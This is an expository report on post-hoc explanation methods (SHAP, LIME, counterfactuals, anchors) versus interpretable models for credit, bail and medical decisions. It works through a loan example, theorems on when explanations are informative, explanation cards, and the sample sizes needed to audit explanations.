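# Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models: what each offers courts, regulators and the people affected when the parties' interests conflict

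## Two ways to make a model's decisions understandable

A predictive model is a calculation that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. Lenders use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again after release. The model takes facts about a person, called features, and returns a score or a decision. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others add up the results of hundreds of decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) or pass the features through millions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow how they turn a person's features into a score.

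The larger models are called black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions their owners keep secret. A function can be secret without being complicated, since its formula may be quite short.

An organization can make a model's decisions understandable in two ways. It can keep a black-box model and run a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation, which describes the output in terms a person can read. Or it can restrict itself from the start to an interpretable model, whose own calculation a person can read and follow, such as a points scorecard or a short list of if-then rules. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, while a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may match it well or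 badly. Rudin argues that organizations should use interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that looks at three features: yearly income and savings, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past year. Its formula is

score = 2 × income + savings − 3 × missed payments

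and it approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant has an income of 4, savings of 1 and one missed payment. Her score is 8 + 1 − 3 = 6, and the lender refuses her. The average applicant, in round figures, has an income of 5, savings of 2 and no missed payments, and scores 12.

| Feature | Points per unit | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
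| Savings | +1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Score | | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The formula is already a scorecard, so an applicant who has it needs no further explanation method. She can redo the sum and work out things the lender never mentioned. For example, if she proved that the missed payment was a clerical error, her score would rise to 9 and the lender would still refuse her, which is useful to know before she spends a month on the dispute. The formula shows her that a missed payment lowers her score by three points, though it doesn't settle whether that deduction is fair.

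### How the post-hoc methods work

Now suppose the lender keeps the formula secret and provides a post-hoc explanation instead. Four methods recur in the literature. All of them feed the model altered inputs and observe the outputs, so none requires access to the model's internals.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. The calculation starts from the average score, 12, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on which features came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order (six orders for three features). Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in game theory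 in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares add up exactly to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

For a weighted sum with features that vary independently, the order makes no difference, and each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Income gets 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, savings 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, and missed payments −3 × (1 − 0) = −3. These shares, listed in the last column of the table, sum to −6, the gap between 12 and 6. For other models, the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice software estimates the shares from samples.

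LIME takes a different path. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the black box near a single case with a model simple enough to read. The method generates a few thousand artificial cases by altering the real one, obtains the black box's prediction for each, gives more weight to the artificial cases that lie closer to the real one, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. In symbols, with f for the black box, g for the simple model and π for closeness, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

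Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the artificial cases z, with a penalty for using too many features. The weights of g are the explanation. Around the refused applicant this fit returns 2, 1 and −3, because the lender's formula is a weighted sum everywhere and so also near her.

The standard LIME software for tables of data divides each feature into ranges, four by default, and reports the influence of being in a range, such as an income between 3 and 4.5. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that when the model is a weighted sum, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model ignores get a weight of zero apart from sampling noise. The explanation depends only on which ranges the person falls into, so it stays the same as her income moves within a range but can change completely when her income crosses into the next.

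A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby set of feature values for which the model would have decided differently. It contains no weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. For the applicant here, an income of 6 would have led to approval, since 12 + 1 − 3 = 10. Savings of 5 would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues expect several counterfactuals to exist for most decisions and describe the ideal one as the smallest change that alters the result.

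The smallest change is hard to define. By straight-line distance, the nearest approved point to this applicant has an income of about 4.57, savings of 1.29 and 0.14 missed payments. But missed payments come in whole numbers, and the applicant can't undo past ones. Wachter and colleagues therefore leave the measure of distance to be chosen case by case, based on what the person can change, and often prefer offering a varied set of counterfactuals over just the closest one.

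Finally, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that covers the case being explained and under which the model almost always reaches the same decision, whatever the other features are. The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. At each stage it samples cases that satisfy the candidate rules, queries the model, and keeps the rules with the highest precision, which is the share of sampled cases that get the same decision as the original case. The paper's examples require a precision of at least 95%. Among the rules that pass, the search selects the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most cases. For a model trained on loans from the website Lending Club, one anchor was that a FICO score (a common American credit rating) of 649 or less leads to a prediction of a bad loan.

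For the refused applicant, "income at most 4 and savings at most 1" is an anchor with perfect precision. Everyone who meets it is refused, because their score can be at most 9. "Income at most 4 and at least one missed payment" is nearly as precise, and the only exceptions are some people with savings of 5 or more.

All of these accounts are correct and follow from one formula, but they draw attention to different features. SHAP gives missed payments the largest share, yet the perfect anchor leaves them out, and removing the missed payment from the record does not reverse the decision. An applicant who has the formula can see why these results do not contradict each other. She can even work backwards from the accounts to the formula, but only if she already knows that the score is a weighted sum. If falling one unit short of the average income lowered her score by two points, then each unit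 of income must be worth two points, and she can repeat this for the other features until she has rebuilt the scorecard.

### Why the agreement fails for a black box

It disappears if we change the example slightly, so that the lender deducts the three points for each missed payment only from applicants with an income below 5. The refused applicant still scores 6 and the average applicant still scores 12, so an outsider who sees only these scores can't detect the change.

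In the SHAP calculation, a feature's effect now depends on the order in which the features are revealed. With the average applicant as the sole point of comparison, if income is revealed first, it lowers the score by two points and the missed payment lowers it by three. If the missed payment is revealed first, it has no effect, because income is still at 5, and the drop in income then lowers the score by five. Averaging gives income −3.5, savings −1 and missed payments −1.5. These still sum to −6, but income has replaced missed payments as the main factor. If LIME draws its artificial cases close enough to the applicant, it still returns 2, 1 and −3 and puts missed payments first. If it draws them more widely, some cases fall on the other side of the income line and the weight on income rises. The counterfactual has also changed. An income of 5 is now enough, and gives a score of 11.

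An applicant who reads the new SHAP figures the way she could safely read the old ones will wrongly conclude that removing the missed payment would raise her score to 7.5, when the model would give her 9.

The loan formula has three features and one bend. A black box may have hundreds of features and bends throughout, and then no short formula connects the slope near a person, her distance from the average and her distance from the threshold. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighborhood they use and how they measure error. It also proves that no method can be best across all neighborhoods. A method that works well on weighted sums can still mislead on other models. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME produces potentially misleading artifacts on models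 that split the data into boxes, as decision trees do. Their earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that poor settings can make it miss features that matter. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that common explanations of a single decision do not narrow down how the model treats anyone else unless the recipient already knows of some limit on the model's complexity.

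### One decision and the whole model

All the explanations so far concern one refused applicant. Specialists call these local explanations, and they use "global" for explanations of how a model behaves across a population. "Your missed payment lowered your score by three points" is a local explanation, while "Each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by three points" is a global one. Under the modified formula, the global statement is false, but the local one is still a fair description of the applicant's position.

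*Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) lists the usual global methods. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much the model's error grows. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate the complicated one across all inputs, though it may be too simple to do so accurately. Because these methods describe averages, they are more useful to a developer looking for faults than to someone trying to understand why they were refused.

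Explanations of well-chosen single cases can also be combined to give a picture of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME and later for anchors, with a procedure that picks cases whose explanations together cover as much as possible. On data about people released from prison, a randomly chosen anchor covered on average only 4.8% of cases, while ten anchors picked by the procedure together covered about half. A person who receives one explanation learns far less about the model. If she suspects that the lender treats people from her neighborhood worse than others, she can't check this from an accurate explanation of her own refusal, because she needs to compare decisions across people.

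An interpretable model serves both purposes at once, at least when it is small. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any. People can inspect a weighted sum with hundreds of features one weight at a time, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Molnar also points out that the border between the two approaches is blurry, because multiplying each feature in a weighted sum by its weight and subtracting the average gives Shapley values, as it did for the loan.

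### Shared interests and opposed interests

Whether these gaps do harm depends a good deal on who is explaining what to whom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the same thing from the explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict.

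Debugging is the clearest case in which the parties' interests align. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the model had learned a quirk of the collection. The people running the explanation method also wanted to find the flaw. Even an imperfect explanation could help them, since they could try another method, change its settings or check a suspicion against the data. Interests align in a similar way in scientific research and, to a degree, in medicine, where a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer has good reason to give doctors helpful explanations.

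When a lender refuses a loan, by contrast, the applicant may want to show that the refusal was discriminatory or mistaken, and the lender, expecting this, has no incentive to give her an explanation that would help. The same is true when a defendant disputes a risk score that a prosecutor relies on. In this report, the provider is whoever runs the model and explains it, the recipient is whoever gets the explanation, and an examiner is an outsider, such as an auditor or a court's expert, who checks it.

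A provider can steer an explanation without lying. In the loan example, it can choose between two true counterfactuals, one about income and one about savings. It can also choose the comparison group for SHAP. Compared with people who have an income of 4, savings of 1 and no missed payments, and who score 9, the applicant falls three points short, and SHAP attributes the entire shortfall to her missed payment. Compared with people who have an income of 6, savings of 1 and one missed payment, and who score 10, she falls four points short, and SHAP attributes the entire shortfall to her income. Both sets of figures are computed correctly, so a lender that would rather discuss the applicant's payment record than how the model treats low incomes can choose the first group.

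People who deal with each other repeatedly normally have a reason to give honest explanations, since an adviser whose reasons keep turning out to be false loses her clients. Bordt and colleagues observe that this incentive requires a recipient who can test the explanations and a provider who expects to deal with her again, and neither condition holds when a person applies once for a loan and receives one letter. They also note that technical papers on explanation methods mostly assume, without stating it, that the parties cooperate, while the legal debate about a right to explanation is mostly about disputes.

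### The audiences

An explanation that satisfies one audience can be useless to another. Developers want to find faults and can understand technical output. They usually have the model itself, so an explanation is one of several tools they can use.

Professional users act on the output of a model they did not build. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. Their method, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor weighs that list against her own knowledge of the patient. A loan officer and a judge who consults a risk score before setting bail are in the same position. Such users need to know which factors the model omits as well as which it uses. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not include the seriousness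 of the current offense, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

According to Wachter and colleagues, people affected by a decision have three practical aims: to understand it, to contest it if it is wrong, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time, which is often called recourse. Contestation and recourse require different information. Someone seeking recourse takes the model as given, so "an income of 6" is a usable answer. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to show that a fact in her file is false, that the rule should not have applied to her, or that it treats some group unlawfully. The income figure does not help her show any of these.

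Unlike judges who consult a model, judges who rule on a dispute about one have to decide whether the evidence supports a party's claim about how the model works. They usually depend on experts to tell them. In such a dispute, an explanation is one side's evidence, and the other side will want the means to test it.

Supervisors, such as banking and insurance regulators, look at an institution's models as a whole, partly to protect customers and partly to check that the institution understands its own risks. Even they have no common definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, report that American agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD's principles define it by whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. The lender's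 formula would meet both definitions. A list of SHAP shares in a refusal letter might seem to meet the second, but a supervisor who has to judge the model across all its customers needs more. In its guidance, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors therefore expects auditors and supervisors to require more detailed technical information than policyholders do.

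## What mathematics says a post-hoc explanation can reveal

As the loan example showed, what an explanation reveals depends on what its recipient already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues based a definition on this and used it to prove how much prior knowledge the recipient needs for each explanation method they studied.

### What makes an explanation informative

The set F contains every function that the recipient considers possible. If she knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, F contains every decision tree. Once she hears the prediction, she can discard every function that would have given a different one, which leaves a smaller set, F_predict. When she receives the explanation, she discards every function that does not fit it, which leaves F_explain.

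Some explanations remove no functions at this last step. "We refused you because your score was 6" fits every function in F_predict, and Günther and colleagues call such an explanation trivial. But removing a few functions is not enough to make an explanation useful. The gradient, for example, is the slope of the score in each feature at the applicant's position. A decision tree's output is flat between its cut-offs, so its gradient is almost always zero. A recipient who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out trees with a cut-off exactly at her own income. But for each of those trees there is another she cannot rule out, with the cut-off moved by a cent, and the two treat practically everyone else alike, so she has learned nothing about how the lender decides.

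The definition therefore compares predictions instead of functions. Draw a random sample S of n people from the population, and list every pattern of predictions that a set of functions could produce for them. An explanation is informative if

Pr( patterns of F_explain on S ⊊ patterns of F_predict on S ) > 0

where ⊊ means "is a strictly smaller set than". In words, there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation excludes a pattern that the prediction alone had left open. A method is fully uninformative for F if this chance is zero for every function in F, every sample size and practically every recipient.

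For example, if F contains only weighted sums, the slopes 2, 1 and −3 are informative because, together with the applicant's score of 6, they determine everyone else's score.

The definition is lenient in that an explanation need only exclude one pattern for people in a tiny region around the recipient, but it is strict in that the recipient must be able to rule that pattern out with certainty.

### Gradients

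If the recipient knows only that the score is a differentiable function (one without jumps or corners), gradients are fully uninformative. The proof starts with any finite list of other people and any differentiable function g that gives the applicant the right score. We can draw a ball around the applicant small enough to contain nobody on the list. We can then build a function that matches the lender's real function near the centre of the ball, matches g outside it, and changes smoothly in between. This function has exactly the gradient that the lender reported, and it gives everyone on the list the same prediction as g.

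Knowing a limit on the slope does not help, because the slope can still swing from steeply up to steeply down over a very short distance. Knowing that the score stays extremely close to a weighted sum does not help either, because ripples too small to affect almost any decision can give the gradient at one point nearly any value.

Gradients become informative when the recipient also knows a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a move of distance t, the score is within βt²/2 of the straight-line prediction. Suppose the applicant's score rises by 2 points per unit of income at her position, and she knows that β is 1. One more unit of income must then add between 1.5 and 2.5 points. But she needs 4 points to get the loan, and the gain she can be sure of from t more units, 2t − t²/2, never exceeds 2. Günther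 and colleagues accordingly treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

The negative results also apply to anything a recipient could calculate from the gradient alone. LIME's weights can be approximated from the gradient when its artificial cases lie very near the applicant and the model is smooth.

### SHAP shares

SHAP draws on the model's behavior far from the applicant, so it might seem likely to reveal more. With d features, the share of feature j is

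Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that excludes j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. The value v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J take the person's values and the software draws the other features from the whole population. Another version draws the other features only from people who share the person's values for the features in J. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other. The theorems here concern the version in the formula, which the standard software offers.

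A model with two yes-or-no features is small enough to work through by hand. The features are independent, each is 1 for half the population, and an output of 1 means approval.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B each output 0 for an applicant whose features are both 1, and each model's output averages 0.5 over the population. In model A, fixing either feature alone at 1 leaves the average at 0.5, so each feature's share is ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. In model B, fixing either feature alone at 1 lowers the average to 0.25, so each feature's share is again ½ × (0.25 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.25) = −0.25.

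The two explanations are identical, and both are correct. But if the applicant changes both features, model A still outputs 0, while model B outputs 1. She needs to change exactly one feature under A and both under B, and she cannot tell from the shares which model applies to her.

The shares sum to −0.5, the gap between her prediction and the average, so she can deduce that the average output is 0.5. This rules out, for instance, a model that refuses everybody. The explanation also reduces her three unknown outputs to one. Any model that outputs b when a single feature is 1, and 2 − 2b when neither is, produces the same shares, for every b between 0.5 and 1. Models A and B are the two ends of that range. The explanation is therefore informative by the definition above, although she still can't learn from it what she most needs to know. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative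 in general for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, provided that the population reaches every cell.

The proviso about the population matters because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that no real person has. If two features always move together, real people occupy only the diagonal of the grid, and the model's outputs off the diagonal can produce any shares the model allows without changing any real decision. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is fully uninformative in this case if the recipient already knows the average output.

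For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP is fully uninformative even when the population covers the whole space. A person's SHAP shares depend only on the overall average and on the model's outputs for people who match that person exactly in at least one feature. When features vary continuously, no two people in a random sample match in any feature. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled person, assign any output inside it, and restore the overall average by adjusting its output elsewhere.

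The same holds for a generalized additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) if each curve is a tree of unlimited depth. This is perhaps the most surprising case, because for additive models SHAP gives exactly how far each curve is above or below its average at the person's value. But when a curve can jump anywhere, its height at one point does not limit its height at any other. Someone who can see the whole curve, as an interpretable additive model allows, does not have this problem.

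SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions, because such a tree has at most 2^K end points, called leaves. A function that uses all of them on the sample has none left to correct the average. The guarantee can be weak. For a tree with ten levels, the proof rules out a joint pattern of predictions for about a thousand people, and it doesn't give the applicant a way to turn that into advice.

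### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor with a precision of 100% is informative however complex the model is, because it marks out a box of real people who all get the same decision. If the anchor allows exceptions, it becomes fully uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can place its exceptions in tiny boxes around whichever people the recipient asks about and still meet the stated precision.

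This result depends heavily on the demand for certainty. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95%, and the recipient picks twenty people at random from those who meet the rule. The chance that all twenty are exceptions is about one in 10²⁶. Most people would consider that pattern excluded, but under the definition it isn't, because some tree could produce it. Günther and colleagues leave a version of their framework based on high probability to future research. Until someone develops it, "uninformative" should not be read as "no evidence at all".

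A counterfactual is informative for any tree or continuous function if the provider guarantees that no closer one exists, because everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual must then get the same decision as the applicant. Without that guarantee, the recipient learns the decision only at a single point, and a complex function can give any decision at the points around it. The software people use searches by rules of thumb and gives no such guarantee. Finding the smallest change to any one feature is easier but does not help, because the guarantee then covers only people who differ from the applicant in a single feature, and randomly chosen people differ in more than one.

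Even a guaranteed counterfactual can mislead someone who acts on it. Suppose a lender looks only at income, and approves incomes from 6 to 6.8 and from 9 upward. (A model can pick up a gap like this from a few unusual records.) An applicant with an income of 4 is correctly told that an income of 6 would have led to approval, and no closer income would have worked. She finds a better job and applies again with an income of 7, but the lender refuses her. The guarantee meant that every income above 2 and below 6 would be refused, but it didn't cover incomes above 6.

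She needed a guarantee that a higher income would never count against her. Limiting the depth of the tree would not have provided it, because the lender's rule has only two levels. The first tests whether income is above 6.8. The second tests whether it is at least 9 if so, or at least 6 if not.

Knowing a limit on how fast the score can change also helps, if the lender reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose the score never changes by more than 3 points per unit of distance, approval requires 10 points, and the counterfactual scores 11.5. Then everyone within half a unit of the counterfactual scores at least 10 and is approved.

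Günther and colleagues' main results, by method, are as follows.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
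| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the provider reports the score |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

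If a method is fully uninformative for one person, collecting its explanations from any finite number of people doesn't help, except that overlapping anchors can sometimes combine into one that has no exceptions. Applicants who pool their refusal letters can still learn something by comparing the decisions, but where the method fails, the explanations add nothing certain to that comparison.

### Asking a narrower question

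Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation rules out anything at all. A recipient usually has a more specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether methods that assign each feature a number can answer such questions.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference population. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients along a line from a reference case to the person's case.

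The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the person's value, and the reference population must include some people outside the range the question concerns. A single such training record is enough. Second, the recipient must be unable to rule out models that combine the local behavior in question with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, everywhere else. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough to do this.

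Now let the recipient use the shares in any way she likes, tossing coins if she wants, to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near her. Take her chance of answering "rises" correctly, in the worst case over all the rising models, and add her chance of answering "falls" correctly, in the worst case over all the falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

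where the two terms are the statisticians' names for these two chances. Someone who ignores the shares and tosses a fair coin scores exactly 1.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, income. Completeness forces income's share to equal the prediction minus the average. If the applicant's score is 6 and the average is 12, income gets −6 whether the score rises or falls as income goes from 3.9 to 4.1. Either is possible because the model's outputs at other incomes can offset any effect on the average. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

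Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the failure does not need a contrived model. They took curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, which are much simpler than the theorem's assumptions require, and drew a at random from a bell curve. They then compared the sign of the share with the sign of the slope at x = 1. For reference populations within a certain range, the signs disagree for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

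The theorem does not apply to weighted sums, for which the shares do determine the slope, or to LIME, anchors or counterfactuals, which lack the two properties. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which is correct if the change in question is small enough. This is consistent with the earlier finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, because that finding is about other people drawn at random, none of whom will be close enough to the applicant.

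The recipient can also drop the explanation and query the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, she can try n random values of that feature and see whether the output moves. If the output never changes faster than L per unit, and she is looking for a change of at least ε within a distance δ, her chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and she never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a change of 1% in the output and a range of 5% in the feature, five queries give her a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features she wants to vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries. A developer can run those in moments, whereas an applicant with one letter cannot run any.

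### From worst cases to models in use

These theorems cover every function that the recipient of an explanation cannot rule out. They show that some deep tree or neural network would make a given explanation worthless, but not that a particular lender has fitted one. Training on real data does not produce arbitrary functions. The proofs also assume continuous features, whereas a credit file contains many whole numbers and categories, so some of the results do not apply to it as they stand.

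Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the theory carried over to neural networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, including one on credit approval, and three collections of images. For a sample of cases, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction raised the output. They then tried to predict from the explanation both that direction and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, though not reliably, and no method did much better than guessing on images.

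The test of direction is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treats a larger share as a sign that raising the feature helps. In the loan example, this fails even for the plain weighted sum. Income has a share of −2 because the applicant earns less than average, but earning more would raise her score. A recipient who takes the average into account avoids this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published uses of the methods, so their result is good evidence that a common way of reading SHAP fails, but weaker evidence that the shares contain no information. The test of sensitivity uses only the size of the share, so this objection applies less to it.

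Some ordinary models also show the problems the theorems describe. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained two models on California census data to predict whether a person has a high income. With a single decision tree ten levels deep, the prediction stayed favorable when working hours rose beyond the increase a counterfactual recommended. With a random forest, which combined the votes of 20 trees, a slight increase beyond the counterfactual brought back the unfavorable prediction. On heart disease records, they found a patient whose predicted risk fell with age, although the SHAP values of similar patients rose with age. That model consisted of 100 trees, each only three levels deep. These cases show that standard software can produce the problem without anyone intending it. They are weak evidence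 of how common it is, because the researchers chose them as illustrations, but experiments do find that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction.

How much weight a recipient should give the worst case depends on who chose the model. A developer can check how complex her own network is, but a loan applicant has to trust the lender that the model is simple. The theorems apply even when the lender is honest and computes the explanation perfectly, because the information is still missing. But without some assurance about the model, the applicant cannot tell an honest lender with a smooth model from one whose model would make the explanation useless.

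### Explanation cards

The proofs also point to a remedy. If an explanation becomes informative once the recipient knows how the model behaves nearby, the provider can supply that knowledge with the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose doing this with an explanation card, a short document that accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions the recipient may draw from it.

People tend to assume things that a counterfactual explanation alone does not support. For example, a 32-year-old with a balance of $4,000 hears that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan, and plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan works only if a balance above $14,000 is also acceptable and the advice still holds when she is 34. She may also assume that the lender would give similar applicants similar advice.

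Their sample card uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the days of the Deutsche Mark. The lender has refused an applicant who has no savings, and advises her to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. The card then adds the following:

- The advice remains valid for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other credits make no difference.
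- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her, among other things, may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice.

A bare counterfactual omits conditions like the one about the checking account. An applicant unaware of it might open a checking account and a savings account on the same visit to the bank, and so lose the loan she was saving to qualify for. The condition also looks odd as lending policy, which gives her or an examiner a reason to ask about it.

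To issue this card, the lender first finds a counterfactual. For this step, the researchers used DiCE, a program that searches by trial and improvement. The lender then looks up the leaf of the tree that contains the counterfactual. The questions on the path to that leaf define a box in which everyone gets approval, so the advice stays valid anywhere in the box. Finally, the lender shifts the box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf. Everyone in the overlap is refused now and would be approved after making the same change.

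For a single tree the calculation is exact and takes little computation, because the tree already consists of boxes. Random forests and neural networks are not as conveniently divided, and Günther and colleagues do not demonstrate the loan card on them. The example therefore shows only that the card works well for a single tree, which a lender could simply publish if it is small. The card's second paragraph is little more than one branch of that tree in plain English.

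Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative even if the recipient knows only that the model is continuous. A promise that higher savings never hurt is not enough by itself to make a counterfactual informative, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other feature. That promise would still have answered the question of the applicant whose income rose to 7, so an explanation can also be useful in practice without meeting the mathematical definition of informative.

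Their card for SHAP is meant for a doctor and can handle more complex models. The provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and plots their SHAP values for each feature. It then varies that feature for each of the 50, records how the prediction changes, and draws upper and lower limits around the plot. If the limits are close together, the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the feature affects the prediction. If they are far apart, as they are for the patient whose risk fell with age, she knows she can't use it that way. The limits are estimates, unlike the loan card's box, which is a guarantee, because they come from 50 patients and not from everyone who might resemble them.

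Nobody has yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The recipient also can't see the tree and has to trust the lender to describe the box honestly. Still, a card commits the lender to more than a counterfactual does, because it applies to everyone in a region rather than to one exact combination of features that hardly anyone will ever match. A single applicant who meets the card's conditions and is still refused proves it false, unless the lender has changed its model in the meantime.

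## Whether an explanation lets anyone check or contest a decision

Ordinary anchors and LIME weights, unlike an explanation card, allow exceptions, so a single case that doesn't fit them doesn't prove them wrong. To find out whether a provider's explanations match its model, an examiner has to collect many decisions and count the exceptions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions this takes.

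### How many cases an examiner needs

Their examiner has about as much information as an association of applicants would. She gets a random sample of people, the decision each received, and the explanation that came with it. She can't look inside the model or submit cases of her own.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat each explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions in that region. An anchor's region is a box, and its rule gives everyone in the box the same decision. For LIME and gradients, the region is roughly a ball around the person, and the rule is a weighted sum of features. Their results do not cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region its feature attributions describe.

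An explanation's error is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives a different decision from the model. The examiner sets a limit γ on this error, say 10%, and estimates what share of all explanations reach it. (An average error would be simpler, but it could hide a provider whose explanations are terrible for a few people and accurate for the rest.) The audit succeeds if

L(γ(1 + ε₁)) − ε₂ ≤ estimate ≤ L(γ(1 − ε₁)) + ε₂

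where L(γ) is the true share of explanations with an error of γ or more, ε₁ allows some leeway for explanations close to the limit, and ε₂ allows some leeway in the estimate itself. Otherwise the audit fails. A failed audit is therefore a wrong estimate, and it can happen with an honest provider as easily as with a dishonest one.

The number of cases the examiner needs depends mainly on λ, the share of the population inside the smallest region. To measure an explanation's error, the examiner needs people from its region, and a sample of n people may contain only nλ of them on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there is a model and a set of anchors on which the audit fails at least a third of the time unless the sample is roughly as large as 1/λ. Combining small amounts of data from many regions does not remove this requirement, because the proof constructs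 models for which a handful of people per region provide no information about the explanations' accuracy. A sample that is a large enough multiple of 1/λ is sufficient. The examiner divides it into two parts and uses the people in one part to check the explanations given to the other.

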